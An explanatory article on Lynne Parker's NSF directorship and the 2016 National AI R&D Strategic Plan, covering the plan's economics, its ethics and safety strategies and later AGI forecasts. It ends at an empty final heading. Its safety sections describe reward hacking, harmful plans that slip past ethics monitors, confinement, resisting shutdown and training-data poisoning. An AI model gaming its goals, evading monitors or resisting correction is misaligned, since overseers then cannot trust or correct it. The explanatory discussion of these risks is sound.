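# Lynne Parker at the National Science Foundation and the 2016 National AI R&D Strategic Plan

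## What did Lynne Parker do at NSF, and how was the 2016 plan written?

Lynne Parker is an American roboticist who directed the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS) at the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2015 and 2016. NSF is the US agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities, and IIS funds most of its work on artificial intelligence. In 2016 Parker also co-chaired the interagency task force that wrote *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, the first US national plan for AI research. The plan came out that October, in the last months of the Obama administration, and listed seven priorities for federally funded research without attaching a budget to them.

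By then, federal agencies had funded AI research for decades. But a recent decade of increasingly accurate results in machine learning, in which a program improves from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, had attracted a great deal of commercial money. The government had no interagency group specifically to coordinate AI research.

### Parker's career and her dates at NSF

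Parker's research was on getting several robots to cooperate. She started in 1986 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research center in Tennessee, and left in 1989 for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her group at Oak Ridge had one robot at the time and was building a second, as she recalled in ORNL Review's *Lynne Parker's Cooperative Robots*, and she meant to work on the new problem of making robots act together. Her 1994 dissertation presented ALLIANCE, a distributed architecture for robot teams, in which no central controller assigns tasks. According to *Lynne Parker*, a biography on the website of ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, it was the first doctoral dissertation anywhere on multi-robot systems. The dissertation earned her a presidential award for early-career scientists.

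She returned to Oak Ridge, stayed until 2002, and then joined the University of Tennessee faculty in Knoxville, where she founded the Distributed Intelligence Laboratory. In *Robotics History*, an IEEE.tv oral-history interview, she described her main work as research on robots that work with people and infer what to do without a command. When she came to NSF, she was a working researcher in one of the fields her division funded.

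Accounts of her time there differ, and some extend her directorship to 2018. Drobnis (2014), in *National Science Foundation Appoints New Director*, reprinted the letter in which Farnam Jahanian, then head of NSF's computing directorate, announced her appointment on 31 July 2014, effective January 2015. Two later biographies, CNAS's *Dr. Lynne E. Parker* and the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Lynne E. Parker, Ph.D*, both give a term of two years, 2015 and 2016. The 2018 date probably comes from her later roles. She returned to Tennessee as an associate dean but kept a role at NSF with the title of "Expert", and in 2018 she moved to the White House science office. NSF's AI work in 2017 and 2018 therefore falls outside her directorship.

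### What the division funds and what its director decides

IIS covers more than AI in the narrow sense. In *Overview of NSF investments and administration activities in AI* (2018), James Kurose, who had succeeded Jahanian as head of the computing directorate, listed databases, social computing and interface design under the division, along with machine learning, computer vision, robotics, speech and language, and automated reasoning. He put AI funding in the division's three core programs at $104 million. That figure dates from a year and a half after Parker left, so it is only a rough guide to how much of her budget went to AI.

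Parker's division, IIS, spent $194.58 million in fiscal year 2015, about a fifth of the directorate's money, according to *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of the National Science Foundation's budget request for 2017. The figure for 2016 was almost unchanged, at $194.80 million. For 2017 the agency requested $207.20 million, a rise of 6.3 percent, but it requested the same percentage increase for every other division of the directorate. Any excitement about AI in those years had not yet given Parker's division a larger share of the directorate's budget.

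A division director at NSF makes the final scientific decision on each proposal, based on a program officer's recommendation. The program officer, a scientist on NSF's staff, first sends the proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten, who judge its intellectual merit and its likely benefit to society. The program officer weighs their advice and recommends an award or a rejection. If the director approves an award, a separate office checks the finances and issues the grant.

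### Smart and Autonomous Systems, and the word "ethical"

The new AI program most clearly from Parker's term is Smart and Autonomous Systems. In the 2017 budget request, NSF described it as research on how intelligent machines sense and operate in changing, hard-to-predict surroundings. That description did not mention ethics, but the call for proposals, the National Science Foundation's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, did. Wright (2016), in *NSF Smart and Autonomous Systems Program*, announced the call to computing researchers on 15 November 2016, about a month before the first deadline.

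NSF asked for physical systems, such as robots, vehicles and sensor networks, with five properties. They were to be

- cognizant, or aware of their own abilities and limits;
- taskable, or able to turn a vague instruction into a plan;
- reflective, or able to learn from experience;
- ethical;
- knowledge-rich, or able to reason with several kinds of knowledge.

For the fourth item, the call described an ethical system as one that follows societal and legal rules and considers the consequences of its actions as well as how to finish its task. Such a system avoids commands that would violate a moral imperative and detects when two imperatives conflict. One of NSF's examples was a drone that turns off its camera when the lens points into a private home.

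It is less clear how much ethics research this led to. NSF expected to spend $16.5 million on 25 to 40 awards across the whole program. It told reviewers to check that every proposal addressed the goal of systems with all five properties, but it also told applicants they did not have to address every theme. A team could presumably win an award with good work on planning and very little on ethics. NSF also excluded research on software with no physical body, which left out most of the AI that people were already using in 2016.

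IIS also led the National Robotics Initiative, a multi-agency program on robots that work beside people. The initiative began before Parker became director, and in his letter Jahanian partly credited her predecessor, Howard Wactlar, for it. In the late-2016 call, NSF said the initiative's next questions were largely about scale, such as how several robots could collaborate with several people, a topic close to Parker's own field. By July 2018, Kurose was listing a second phase, the National Robotics Initiative 2.0, among NSF's AI investments.

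The documents do not support crediting Parker with all of this. Three divisions jointly issued the Smart and Autonomous Systems call. It lists five program officers as contacts, with Reid Simmons of IIS first, and does not list Parker. She was responsible for her division's part, but neither the call nor the budget request identifies who proposed the program or who put "ethical" into it. Her part in the national plan is much better documented.

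### OSTP, the NSTC and NITRD

Three bodies contributed to the plan. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which dates from 1976, advises the president on science. In 2016 its director, John Holdren, also managed the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the White House coordinates research across agencies. The council works through committees and subcommittees. One subcommittee runs the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. The program goes back to a 1991 act of Congress and had 21 member agencies by 2016, according to its October newsletter that year.

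According to the cover letter to the National Science and Technology Council's plan, the plan sets no research agenda for any single agency, and each agency would continue to follow its own mission and budget. Kurose signed the letter as co-chair of the NITRD subcommittee, together with Bryan Biegel, the director of NITRD's coordination office. The subcommittee had commissioned Parker's task force, and Kurose was also her superior at NSF.

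### From announcement to release

On 3 May 2016 the White House announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, along with a series of public workshops. The co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a later set of slides, *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, Garris dated the subcommittee's charter to 6 May and listed its seven functions. One was to publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, in consultation with NITRD.

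On 15 June the subcommittee directed NITRD to produce the plan, and NITRD formed its Task Force on Artificial Intelligence to write it. The subcommittee said the plan should set clear research priorities, concentrate federal money on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and address the supply of trained researchers. The plan's central economic idea, that government should pay for what companies will not, was therefore already in the assignment, which matters when judging Parker's influence.

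The task force drafted the plan from June to September. NITRD gives the release date as 12 October, 119 days after the order, but the cover letter is dated 13 October. The White House released the plan alongside its Frontiers Conference, together with a companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the machine learning subcommittee addressed policy questions such as regulation and jobs. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), an organization of computing researchers, noted that the companion report got more of the press coverage.

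### What the task force had to work from

The task force drew on what agencies knew about their own programs. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, sent a data call, a request for figures and descriptions, to every agency that invested in computing research. The task force also used published work on AI and two kinds of public input.

One was a request for information that OSTP issued in late June, which drew 161 responses. OSTP asked about the workshop topics and how the country should prepare for AI. Drafting had barely begun, so respondents commented on themes rather than a draft.

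The workshops were the other kind. Garris listed five events:

| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic effects |

The plan refers to four workshops, but the National Science and Technology Council counted five in the companion report. The one missing from the plan is probably the Palo Alto workshop, which was part of a larger summit on entrepreneurship. Two of the five took place before NITRD was directed to write the plan, and the results went mainly into the companion report. The workshops look more like background to the plan than a consultation on it.

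### Who wrote it

Parker's co-chair was Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Ten further members sat on the task force:

- Milton Corn of the National Institutes of Health, Nikunj Oza of the space agency NASA, Robinson Pino of the Department of Energy, Garris himself, and Gregory Shannon of OSTP;
- John Launchbury of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Richard Linderman of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and Steven Knox of the National Security Agency;
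- Scott Tousley of the Department of Homeland Security and William Ford of the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department.

Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office served as technical coordinator. Six of the twelve people, including Matheny, came from defense, intelligence, homeland security or law enforcement. All twelve held federal posts, and Parker was the only one from NSF.

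In the plan's acknowledgments, the National Science and Technology Council thanked 17 additional people who "helped write, edit, and review the document". Five of them came from NSF: Chaitan Baru, Tatiana Korelsky, Terence Langendoen, Hector Munoz-Avila and Sylvia Spengler. Counting Parker, six of the thirty people credited in the plan were from NSF, while no other civilian agency had more than three.

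No strategy in the plan carries an author's name, and the acknowledgments do not separate the writers from the reviewers. Garris also listed 16 agencies and offices that gave "input/approval", including the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. With so many agencies involved, the plan's wording reflects what they could agree on and is poor evidence of what Parker or Matheny thought.

Parker wrote about the process in "Creation of the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan", an eight-page article published in AI Magazine (Vol. 39 No. 2, 2018) with her as sole author. She had also commented more briefly in the month the plan was released. Rash (2016), in *GPU's Role in Artificial Intelligence Advances Featured at Conference*, reported on a speech by NSF director France Córdova, who had complained that the country was under-investing in AI. Parker followed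 up by email, pointing to Robust Intelligence, one of her division's core programs, as an existing effort to build AI systems that are flexible and resourceful in realistic environments. She cautioned that "it is very difficult to create truly robust AI systems" and wrote that much more research was needed, as the plan had also concluded.

Parker's view demonstrably matches the plan on this point, at least. She argues that systems that work in a tidy setting tend to fail in a messy one, and that public research is needed to make them more reliable. The email doesn't mention ethics or the dangers of more capable AI, and the plan's passages on those subjects aren't evidence of her views.

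### The seven strategies

The plan calls each of its priorities a strategy. In short form they are:

1. Invest for the long term in the next generation of AI.
2. Develop good methods for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Make AI systems safe and secure.
5. Build shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
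6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what AI research workforce the country needs.

Long-term research comes first in the plan and takes up about six pages, more than any other strategy. Safety and security get about three, and ethics gets one.

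## What case did the plan make for long-term federal research?

The task force defended Strategy 1, long-term investment in AI research, on economic grounds. Its reasoning in the National Science and Technology Council's plan runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will put more money into AI, because recent commercial successes have raised the returns they expect.
2. Some important research is a public good, and a company that pays for it cannot keep the full benefit.
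3. Companies will therefore spend too little on that research.
4. The government should pay for it.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and the producer cannot easily keep anyone from using it. A published method for training neural networks is close to a public good. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million to the country, but the company funding it expects to earn only $8 million before competitors adopt the idea. The company would sensibly turn the project down, and the country would miss a net gain of $20 million.

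The companion report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), cited economic research suggesting that R&D spending was only a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for growth. White House economists had also found that doubling or tripling research investment would be a net gain for the country. Both estimates cover research in general, so they are weak evidence about AI in particular. The council conceded that an increase on that scale might be unaffordable and argued for a targeted one, since agencies reported that AI researchers could put much more money to good use.

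Separately from its public-goods argument, the task force wanted federal money for uses of AI that are not aimed at consumers, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection. These uses have too few paying customers, whether or not competitors can copy the idea. The plan's best example is NSF-funded work on game theory for security. A police force with few patrols and many targets cannot guard everything, and an attacker can learn a fixed schedule. The software randomizes the schedule, taking into account the value of each target and how an attacker would probably respond. Los Angeles International Airport has used a version since 2008, the Federal Air Marshals Service since 2009 and the Coast Guard since 2011.

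The task force's baseline was the federal government's 2015 spending on unclassified AI research, about $1.1 billion. The companion report gives a preliminary figure of $1.2 billion for 2016. Parker's division accounted for at most about 18 percent of the 2015 total, since its whole budget was no larger than that. The public-goods argument implies that companies alone would fund too little research, but it doesn't show whether $1.1 billion in federal spending was already enough to make up the difference.

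### The evidence from history

The two main examples of successful long-term research in NITRD's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* are the World Wide Web and deep learning, the family of methods based on many-layered neural networks. The task force dated the foundations of both to the 1960s and counted more than 30 years of continued research before either became transformative. Researchers who spoke to the White House in 2016 gave a shorter estimate of 15 years or more from the laboratory to industrial maturity.

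Two successes chosen in hindsight can show that a long wait is sometimes worth it, but an agency can't use them to estimate how many 30-year research projects fail.

The 30-year figure also oversimplifies the deep learning case. The task force explained that early neural networks could solve only very simple problems. They became practical for hard ones after parallel hardware arrived and researchers adapted their algorithms to it. That hardware was largely the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers had developed for video games, so part of the wait was for a chip that a consumer market paid for. This is still a decent argument for public funding, since no company in 1975 had much reason to keep working on an idea until the right chip came along. But more federal money might not have shortened the wait.

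### What Strategy 1 covers

The task force described long-term research as "one of the most important Federal research priorities". It also said, in the caption to a diagram of the plan, that the order of the strategies does not indicate their importance. These statements are compatible, but they give little help to an agency choosing between, for example, robotics and safety research.

Strategy 1 has nine research lines. On data, the task force wanted better ways to clean large datasets and find inconsistencies in them, and learning methods that combine several kinds of data, such as text and images. It also wanted systems that can learn from little data, handle rare events, and use existing knowledge, such as the law of gravity or a social norm, without having to relearn it from examples. On perception, it mainly wanted sensors and software that can handle cluttered, changing scenes. It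 also called for a framework to calculate how uncertainty in sensor data carries through every later step. For example, if a robot's camera misjudges distances by up to ten percent, the robot's estimate of how likely its path is to be clear should reflect that uncertainty.

In the passage on theory, the task force first admitted that researchers did not know why machine learning so often works well in practice. It asked for research on which problems AI algorithms can and cannot solve in principle. It then said this understanding must be developed in the context of existing hardware, which confuses what is solvable in principle with what is practical on current machines. Faster hardware can make solving a problem practical, as it did with neural networks, but it can't make an unsolvable problem solvable.

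The plan covers Parker's own field under "scalable AI systems", meaning teams of AI systems that may include people. A central planner is easier to design, but the team fails if the planner or the link to it fails. Distributed planning avoids that weakness, but its algorithms are harder to write and often less efficient, and they may not find a plan even when one exists. The ALLIANCE architecture in Parker's dissertation used the distributed approach. The task force asked for better methods without favoring either approach. The overlap with Parker's research doesn't show that Parker wrote the passage.

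Under "human-like AI", the task force wanted systems that explain themselves and learn as people do, from a few examples, from instruction or by watching. It contrasted this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo trained on as many games as a person could play in hundreds of years, while a master-level player has played a few thousand. The robotics research includes learning movements from human teachers, crossing rough ground and handling varied objects.

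Two lines of research concern hardware. One would develop chips better suited to AI than GPUs, including "neuromorphic" processors loosely modeled on the brain. The other would use AI to run supercomputers more efficiently, for example by predicting their workload or reducing the movement of data between processor and memory. The plan covers self-improving AI systems separately, under safety.

General AI, the remaining line, is the one on which events have moved furthest from the task force's expectations.

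### The pathology example

The task force illustrated the value of fundamental research with a box on cancer diagnosis work supported by grants from the National Institutes of Health. In a 2016 competition called Camelyon, programs examined images of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread. The task force gave an error rate of 7.5 percent for the best program, 3.5 percent for a pathologist, and 0.5 percent for the two combined, an 85 percent reduction from the pathologist's rate. Most readers would take 7.5 percent to be the share of slides that the program got wrong, and the task force did not suggest any other meaning.

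The numbers come from *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016) by Wang, Khosla and colleagues, whose program won. They trained a neural network on millions of small patches from 270 slides to distinguish tumor from normal tissue. The network estimates the probability of tumor in each patch of a new slide, which produces a heat map. A second program uses 28 measurements of the map, such as the share of tissue that looks like tumor, to calculate the probability that the slide contains cancer.

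The organizers scored these probabilities by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve shows what happens as the threshold for calling a slide cancerous moves from high to low: it plots the share of cancerous slides caught against the share of normal slides wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous slide has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half:

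AUC = P(cancerous slide scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

The program's AUC was 0.925, the pathologist's 0.9664 and the combination's 0.9948. Subtracting each from 1 gives 7.5, 3.4 and 0.5 percent. The task force called these figures "error rates" in the plan, though it gave the pathologist's as 3.5 percent. Wang and colleagues had used the same term for the pathologist and the combination, so the task force was repeating their loose wording.

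A misclassification rate is the share of slides that fall on the wrong side of a chosen threshold. The final test set had 49 slides with cancer and 80 without, according to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*, which makes 3,920 pairs of one cancerous and one normal slide. A program that scored every cancerous slide above every normal one would have an AUC of 1, and an "error rate" of zero in the plan's sense. But if its threshold were so low that it flagged every slide, it would misclassify 80 of the 129, or 62 percent. The misclassification rate can also be lower than the plan's "error rate." If one cancerous slide scored below all the normal ones and the other 48 scored above them, 80 of the 3,920 pairs would be wrong, about 2 percent, but a well-placed threshold would misclassify only one slide, less than 1 percent.

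The 85 percent reduction is therefore in wrongly ordered pairs, and it can't be used to work out how many fewer patients would get a wrong diagnosis. The combination might do better because the program and the pathologist tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct the other. But the result comes from one pathologist and 130 slides, and Wang and colleagues did not explain how they combined the two sets of predictions. By the end of the competition in November 2016, the best program had an AUC of 0.994 by itself, about as good as the combination in the plan. Pathologists scored 0.966 without a time limit and 0.810 with one.

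The example also fits poorly in a chapter on research that companies neglect. The winning team used GoogLeNet, a network that Google researchers had designed, and two of its members, Aditya Khosla and Andrew Beck, co-founded a company, PathAI. Other companies followed. *AI for pathologists* reports a test of a commercial detector from the firm Visiopharm on 172 lymph node slides. Public grants may well have helped start this work, but companies did not need decades to see a market for it.

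### What companies went on to fund

The task force offered two signs that industry would neglect an area of research, which were the lack of a clear near-term profit and the lack of a consumer market. Both depend on the market at the time, which can change well before a long-term project ends. In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council noted in the companion report that academics and commercial labs did most of the basic research in AI, and that the labs regularly published their findings. Companies were already publishing some of the research that, on a simple reading of the public-goods argument, they had little reason to fund.

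The task force was right that private investment would grow. Global corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. By early 2026, generative AI was giving US consumers an estimated $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it. So companies have invested enormous sums, and much of the benefit has gone to other people.

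That is consistent with the public-goods argument, which predicts only that companies will spend less than would be best for society, but it makes the argument hard to use. Nobody can observe the best level of spending, and a general shortfall doesn't show an agency which topics are short of money. Stanford HAI also found that investment was concentrated in a few countries, companies and deals. This could leave whole topics neglected, though a few rich companies could also fund a wide range of research. Rowe's *White House emphasizes AI in updated R & D strategy* quotes a passage from the plan's 2019 update that directs the government to keep re-evaluating its priorities so that it does not needlessly duplicate industry's work. That is probably better than fixing a list of neglected topics in advance.

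General AI is the clearest example of a research topic that has shifted to industry. The task force included it in a plan for areas that industry was unlikely to address, but companies now lead the work on it.

### General AI and its timing

The task force defined narrow AI as systems that perform individual tasks in specialized, well-defined domains, such as speech recognition or translation. By this definition, AlphaGo and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, were both narrow. Each was superhuman at its game but needed major re-engineering to do anything else. General AI would have the flexibility of human intelligence across learning, language, perception, reasoning, creativity and planning, and could apply knowledge from one domain to another.

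The task force wrote that there was no general consensus on when general AI would arrive, but that most AI researchers believed it was "still decades away". It concluded that reaching general AI would take a long, sustained research effort. In the companion report, the National Science and Technology Council went further, agreeing with what it described as a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive for at least decades. The report's cover letter called broad human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. Yet the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. It warned that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip.

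AI systems have since met some of the council's own markers of progress. Researchers at its 2016 meetings often named transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others, as a technical challenge on the way to general AI. The council's example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian, all of which ordinary language models now do.

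Forecasts have also shortened sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The first milestone covers only one profession, so it is narrower than the plan's general AI. The second is closer to it but more demanding for intellectual work, since the task force asked for human breadth, not the level of the best experts.

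Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Lifland and colleagues then extended several trends forward. Their simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

There are reasons to be cautious about the new forecast. It relies heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The group's dates also change a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026),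 one forecaster had already moved the date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that others have shortened their forecasts too. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many skeptics remain. Still, even the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, a 35 percent chance before 2028, is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" before 2036.

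## What did the plan ask of research on ethics and safety?

Strategy 3, on the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, starts from the expectation that autonomous AI systems will follow the norms people apply to one another. NITRD's task force wanted research on how AI affects society and on how to design systems that respect law and ethics. It said the subject needed lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, but nearly all the questions it listed are about design.

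### Fairness and ethical principles

The task force was concerned that programs that rely on large amounts of data could treat people worse because of their gender, age, race or economic class. For example, a hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions tends to repeat any bias in them. The task force asked for proper data collection and for systems whose decisions people can interpret and check for bias. It left open how far, if at all, engineers can build justice and fairness into such systems.

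The plan also didn't define fairness. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. If a lender could predict repayment perfectly and approved exactly the people who would repay, it would approve 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. To approve both groups at the same rate, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not. People defend each rule as fair, and better engineering can't settle which one to use.

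Ethical principles raise a similar problem, because they are usually vague and a program has to be precise. The task force wanted algorithms that verifiably conform to laws, social norms and ethics, and called this "clearly a very challenging task". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) explained in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that engineers can't simply encode the law, because legislators expect people to interpret it flexibly, using shared values that a machine may lack.

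Russell and colleagues also asked how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain material damage. A car that accepts $20,000 of damage to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of injury in effect spends $200 million per injury avoided. Someone has to decide whether that is too much, and neither the law nor ordinary morality sets a figure.

The task force acknowledged that ethics vary with culture, religion and belief. It suggested training data that includes hard moral cases, each labeled with a judgment that users can see. If 55 of 100 people label an action as right and the system learns only the majority answer, it doesn't learn that the other 45 disagreed. The task force also suggested methods for resolving conflicts where strict rules don't work. It thought researchers could develop "acceptable ethics reference frameworks" but did not say who would have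 to accept them.

### Three designs for an ethical system

The task force described three ways to build ethics or safety into a system, without choosing between them.

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, suggested separating the system that does the work from a monitor that checks whether its actions are ethical and legal. A bank could have one program propose trades and another check them for market manipulation. The bank could then change the rules without rebuilding the trading program. The main difficulty is recognizing violations from what the monitor can observe, since a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look harmless. A monitor much weaker than the main system may miss such a plan, but one that is equally capable may itself need monitoring.

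Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, called machine ethics "a wrong approach" in the title of his paper and preferred safety engineering. Engineers would use a precise framework for the system's architecture to ensure that the system does not harm people. But according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people have explicitly programmed. A neural network gets most of its behavior from training, so an engineer can't inspect and certify its rules. Engineers also need to know what counts as harm, which is partly an ethical question.

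Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, proposed logical constraints on action. If A is the set of actions available to a robot and c₁ to cₙ are the constraints, the robot may choose only from the permitted set P:

P = {a in A : a satisfies c₁, c₂, …, cₙ}

Arkin was writing about military robots. His report's title begins "Governing Lethal Behavior", which the plan misprints as "Governing Legal Behavior". The main difficulty is applying the logic to real situations, since a rule against firing on civilians is of little use to a robot that can't tell a civilian from a soldier. P can also be empty if every available action, including doing nothing, breaks some constraint.

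The task force expected more general systems to combine several levels of ethical judgment, such as fast rules for immediate reactions and slower reasoning to justify decisions. That seems sensible, but each level would still have its own difficulties.

### Four sources of danger

Strategy 4 opens with a demanding standard: before an AI system goes into widespread use, there must be assurance that it will operate safely, securely and in a controlled manner. As a research plan, it gave no agency the power to stop a release that fell short. The task force named four sources of danger, citing a 2015 Defense Department presentation on autonomy:

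- Some environments are too complex to test fully. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or a missing lane marking, already give more than a billion combinations.
- Behavior can emerge after release. If a system keeps learning without supervision, its designers may not be able to predict what it will do.
- Programmers can misspecify a goal, so that what they write down differs from what they meant.
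- People respond differently to the same machine. One driver watches the road while the car steers, and another reads.

Russell and colleagues repeated a textbook example of goal misspecification, in which the designers tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. Suppose there are 50 grams of dirt on the floor and the robot's score is the total it collects. If it cleans the floor once and stops, it scores 50. If it then empties its container onto the floor and collects the dirt again, nine times over, it scores 500. The designers should have scored the cleanliness of the floor, for example as minus the grams of dirt left. One cleaning would then earn the maximum score, zero, and dumping the dirt would gain nothing.

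Even the better goal can go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for an environment free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none, which is called reward hacking. The robot might also knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, a side effect that its goal doesn't cover. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything in the building. A crude penalty for any change to the room would make the robot resist changes that people make.

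Amodei and colleagues listed three further problems. People can't check every decision a robot makes, such as whether a stray object is trash or someone's phone. A robot that learns by experiment might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory. Unlike theirs, the task force's list includes the behavior of the people using the system. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for aspects that existing frameworks had missed.

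### The remedies

The task force used medicine to illustrate the need for explainable AI, since doctors need reasons to justify a diagnosis. A doctor can follow how a decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, but such methods are generally less accurate than deep learning. The task force wanted systems that could explain their own results, but it did not settle how much accuracy to give up for that.

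The task force used the manual controls of a car as its model for trust. Drivers can see how the controls work, accept their output, have them evaluated, rely on them to do what the driver intends, and recover control when they want it. The task force also wanted operators to train long enough to learn a system's limits. This training matters because trust is only useful when the system is trustworthy, and under Strategy 2 the task force had warned against both too little trust and too much.

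Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation that it meets its users' needs. Russell and colleagues summarized the difference as "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" In their account, a verification theorem has this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the system's behavior satisfies ψ.

For the vacuum cleaner, φ might be that its dirt sensor works, and ψ that it keeps collecting dirt for as long as it runs. A robot that dumps its dirt and collects it again satisfies ψ, so it passes verification but fails validation. If the sensor clogs, φ is false and the theorem no longer guarantees ψ. Guarantees are even harder to get for learning systems, because the available statistical ones mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and need prohibitively large samples even there.

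The task force wanted systems that run on their own for long periods to be able to detect, diagnose and repair their own malfunctions. Its example was NASA software that detects anomalies in machinery. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the software on a military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times that through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The software is a good use of AI, but predicting when a valve will fail doesn't show how to find a fault in an AI system.

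The task force was concerned about attackers who contaminate training data, alter algorithms or subtly change objects, for instance by wearing prosthetics that fool facial recognition. An attacker could contaminate a self-driving car's training data by adding pictures of stop signs that have a small yellow sticker and are labeled as speed-limit signs. The car might read ordinary stop signs correctly and pass tests on clean data, then drive through an intersection where the attacker has put the same kind of sticker on the stop sign.

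### Two sentences on long-term safety

Strategy 4 ends with two sentences on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". In the first, the task force wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", making substantial changes to their own software in place of human programmers. The process is recursive because a better system may also be better at making the next improvement. In the second sentence, the task force called for four kinds of research to keep such systems safe:

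- Self-monitoring architectures check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals. The part that does the checking must itself survive the modifications.
- Confinement strategies keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it. Evaluators need to see its output, though, so they can't seal it off completely.
- Value learning means inferring what users value or intend, so that programmers don't have to write it all down. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system works backward from a person's behavior to their preferences. It can go wrong when people act against their own preferences, like a smoker who is trying to quit.
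- Value frameworks that provably resist self-modification would keep a system's goals the same however much it rewrites the rest of itself.

Russell and colleagues described a mathematical obstacle to proofs of this kind. A system checking its successor would try to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system powerful enough to express arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't, in the obvious way, prove the soundness of a successor that reasons by the same rules. Russell and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether researchers could get around this.

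Protecting a system's goals can also make them harder to correct. If the vacuum cleaner's flawed goal were protected from change, the flaw would stay. Russell and colleagues therefore included research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to stop people from shutting them down or changing their purpose. The task force left this out of the long-term passage, but mentioned recovering control when it discussed trust.

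### Where the passage came from

The two sentences have no footnote. The task force cited its safety literature earlier in Strategy 4, in a note to its general call for more investment. The note lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Research Priorities*, an article by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on concerns about AI, and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI.

*Research Priorities* is the more likely source for the passage. In it, Russell and colleagues discussed systems that repeatedly improve themselves, "containers" for systems that might misbehave, and ways for machines to learn human values. Amodei and colleagues avoided scenarios about superintelligent agents because they thought these could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their paper, which came out in June 2016, the month the task force began drafting, is closer to the rest of Strategy 4.

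The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on safe and beneficial AI, published an open letter calling for such research. The letter was based on *Research Priorities*, by Russell and colleagues, and had more than 8,000 signatures by the time they described it. The task force cited the letter under Strategy 3, for a quotation about deciding what "good behavior" means. The quoted passage also appears, with slightly different wording, in *Research Priorities*. The letter's influence on the long-term passage was therefore probably indirect, through that document.

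### Was two sentences too little?

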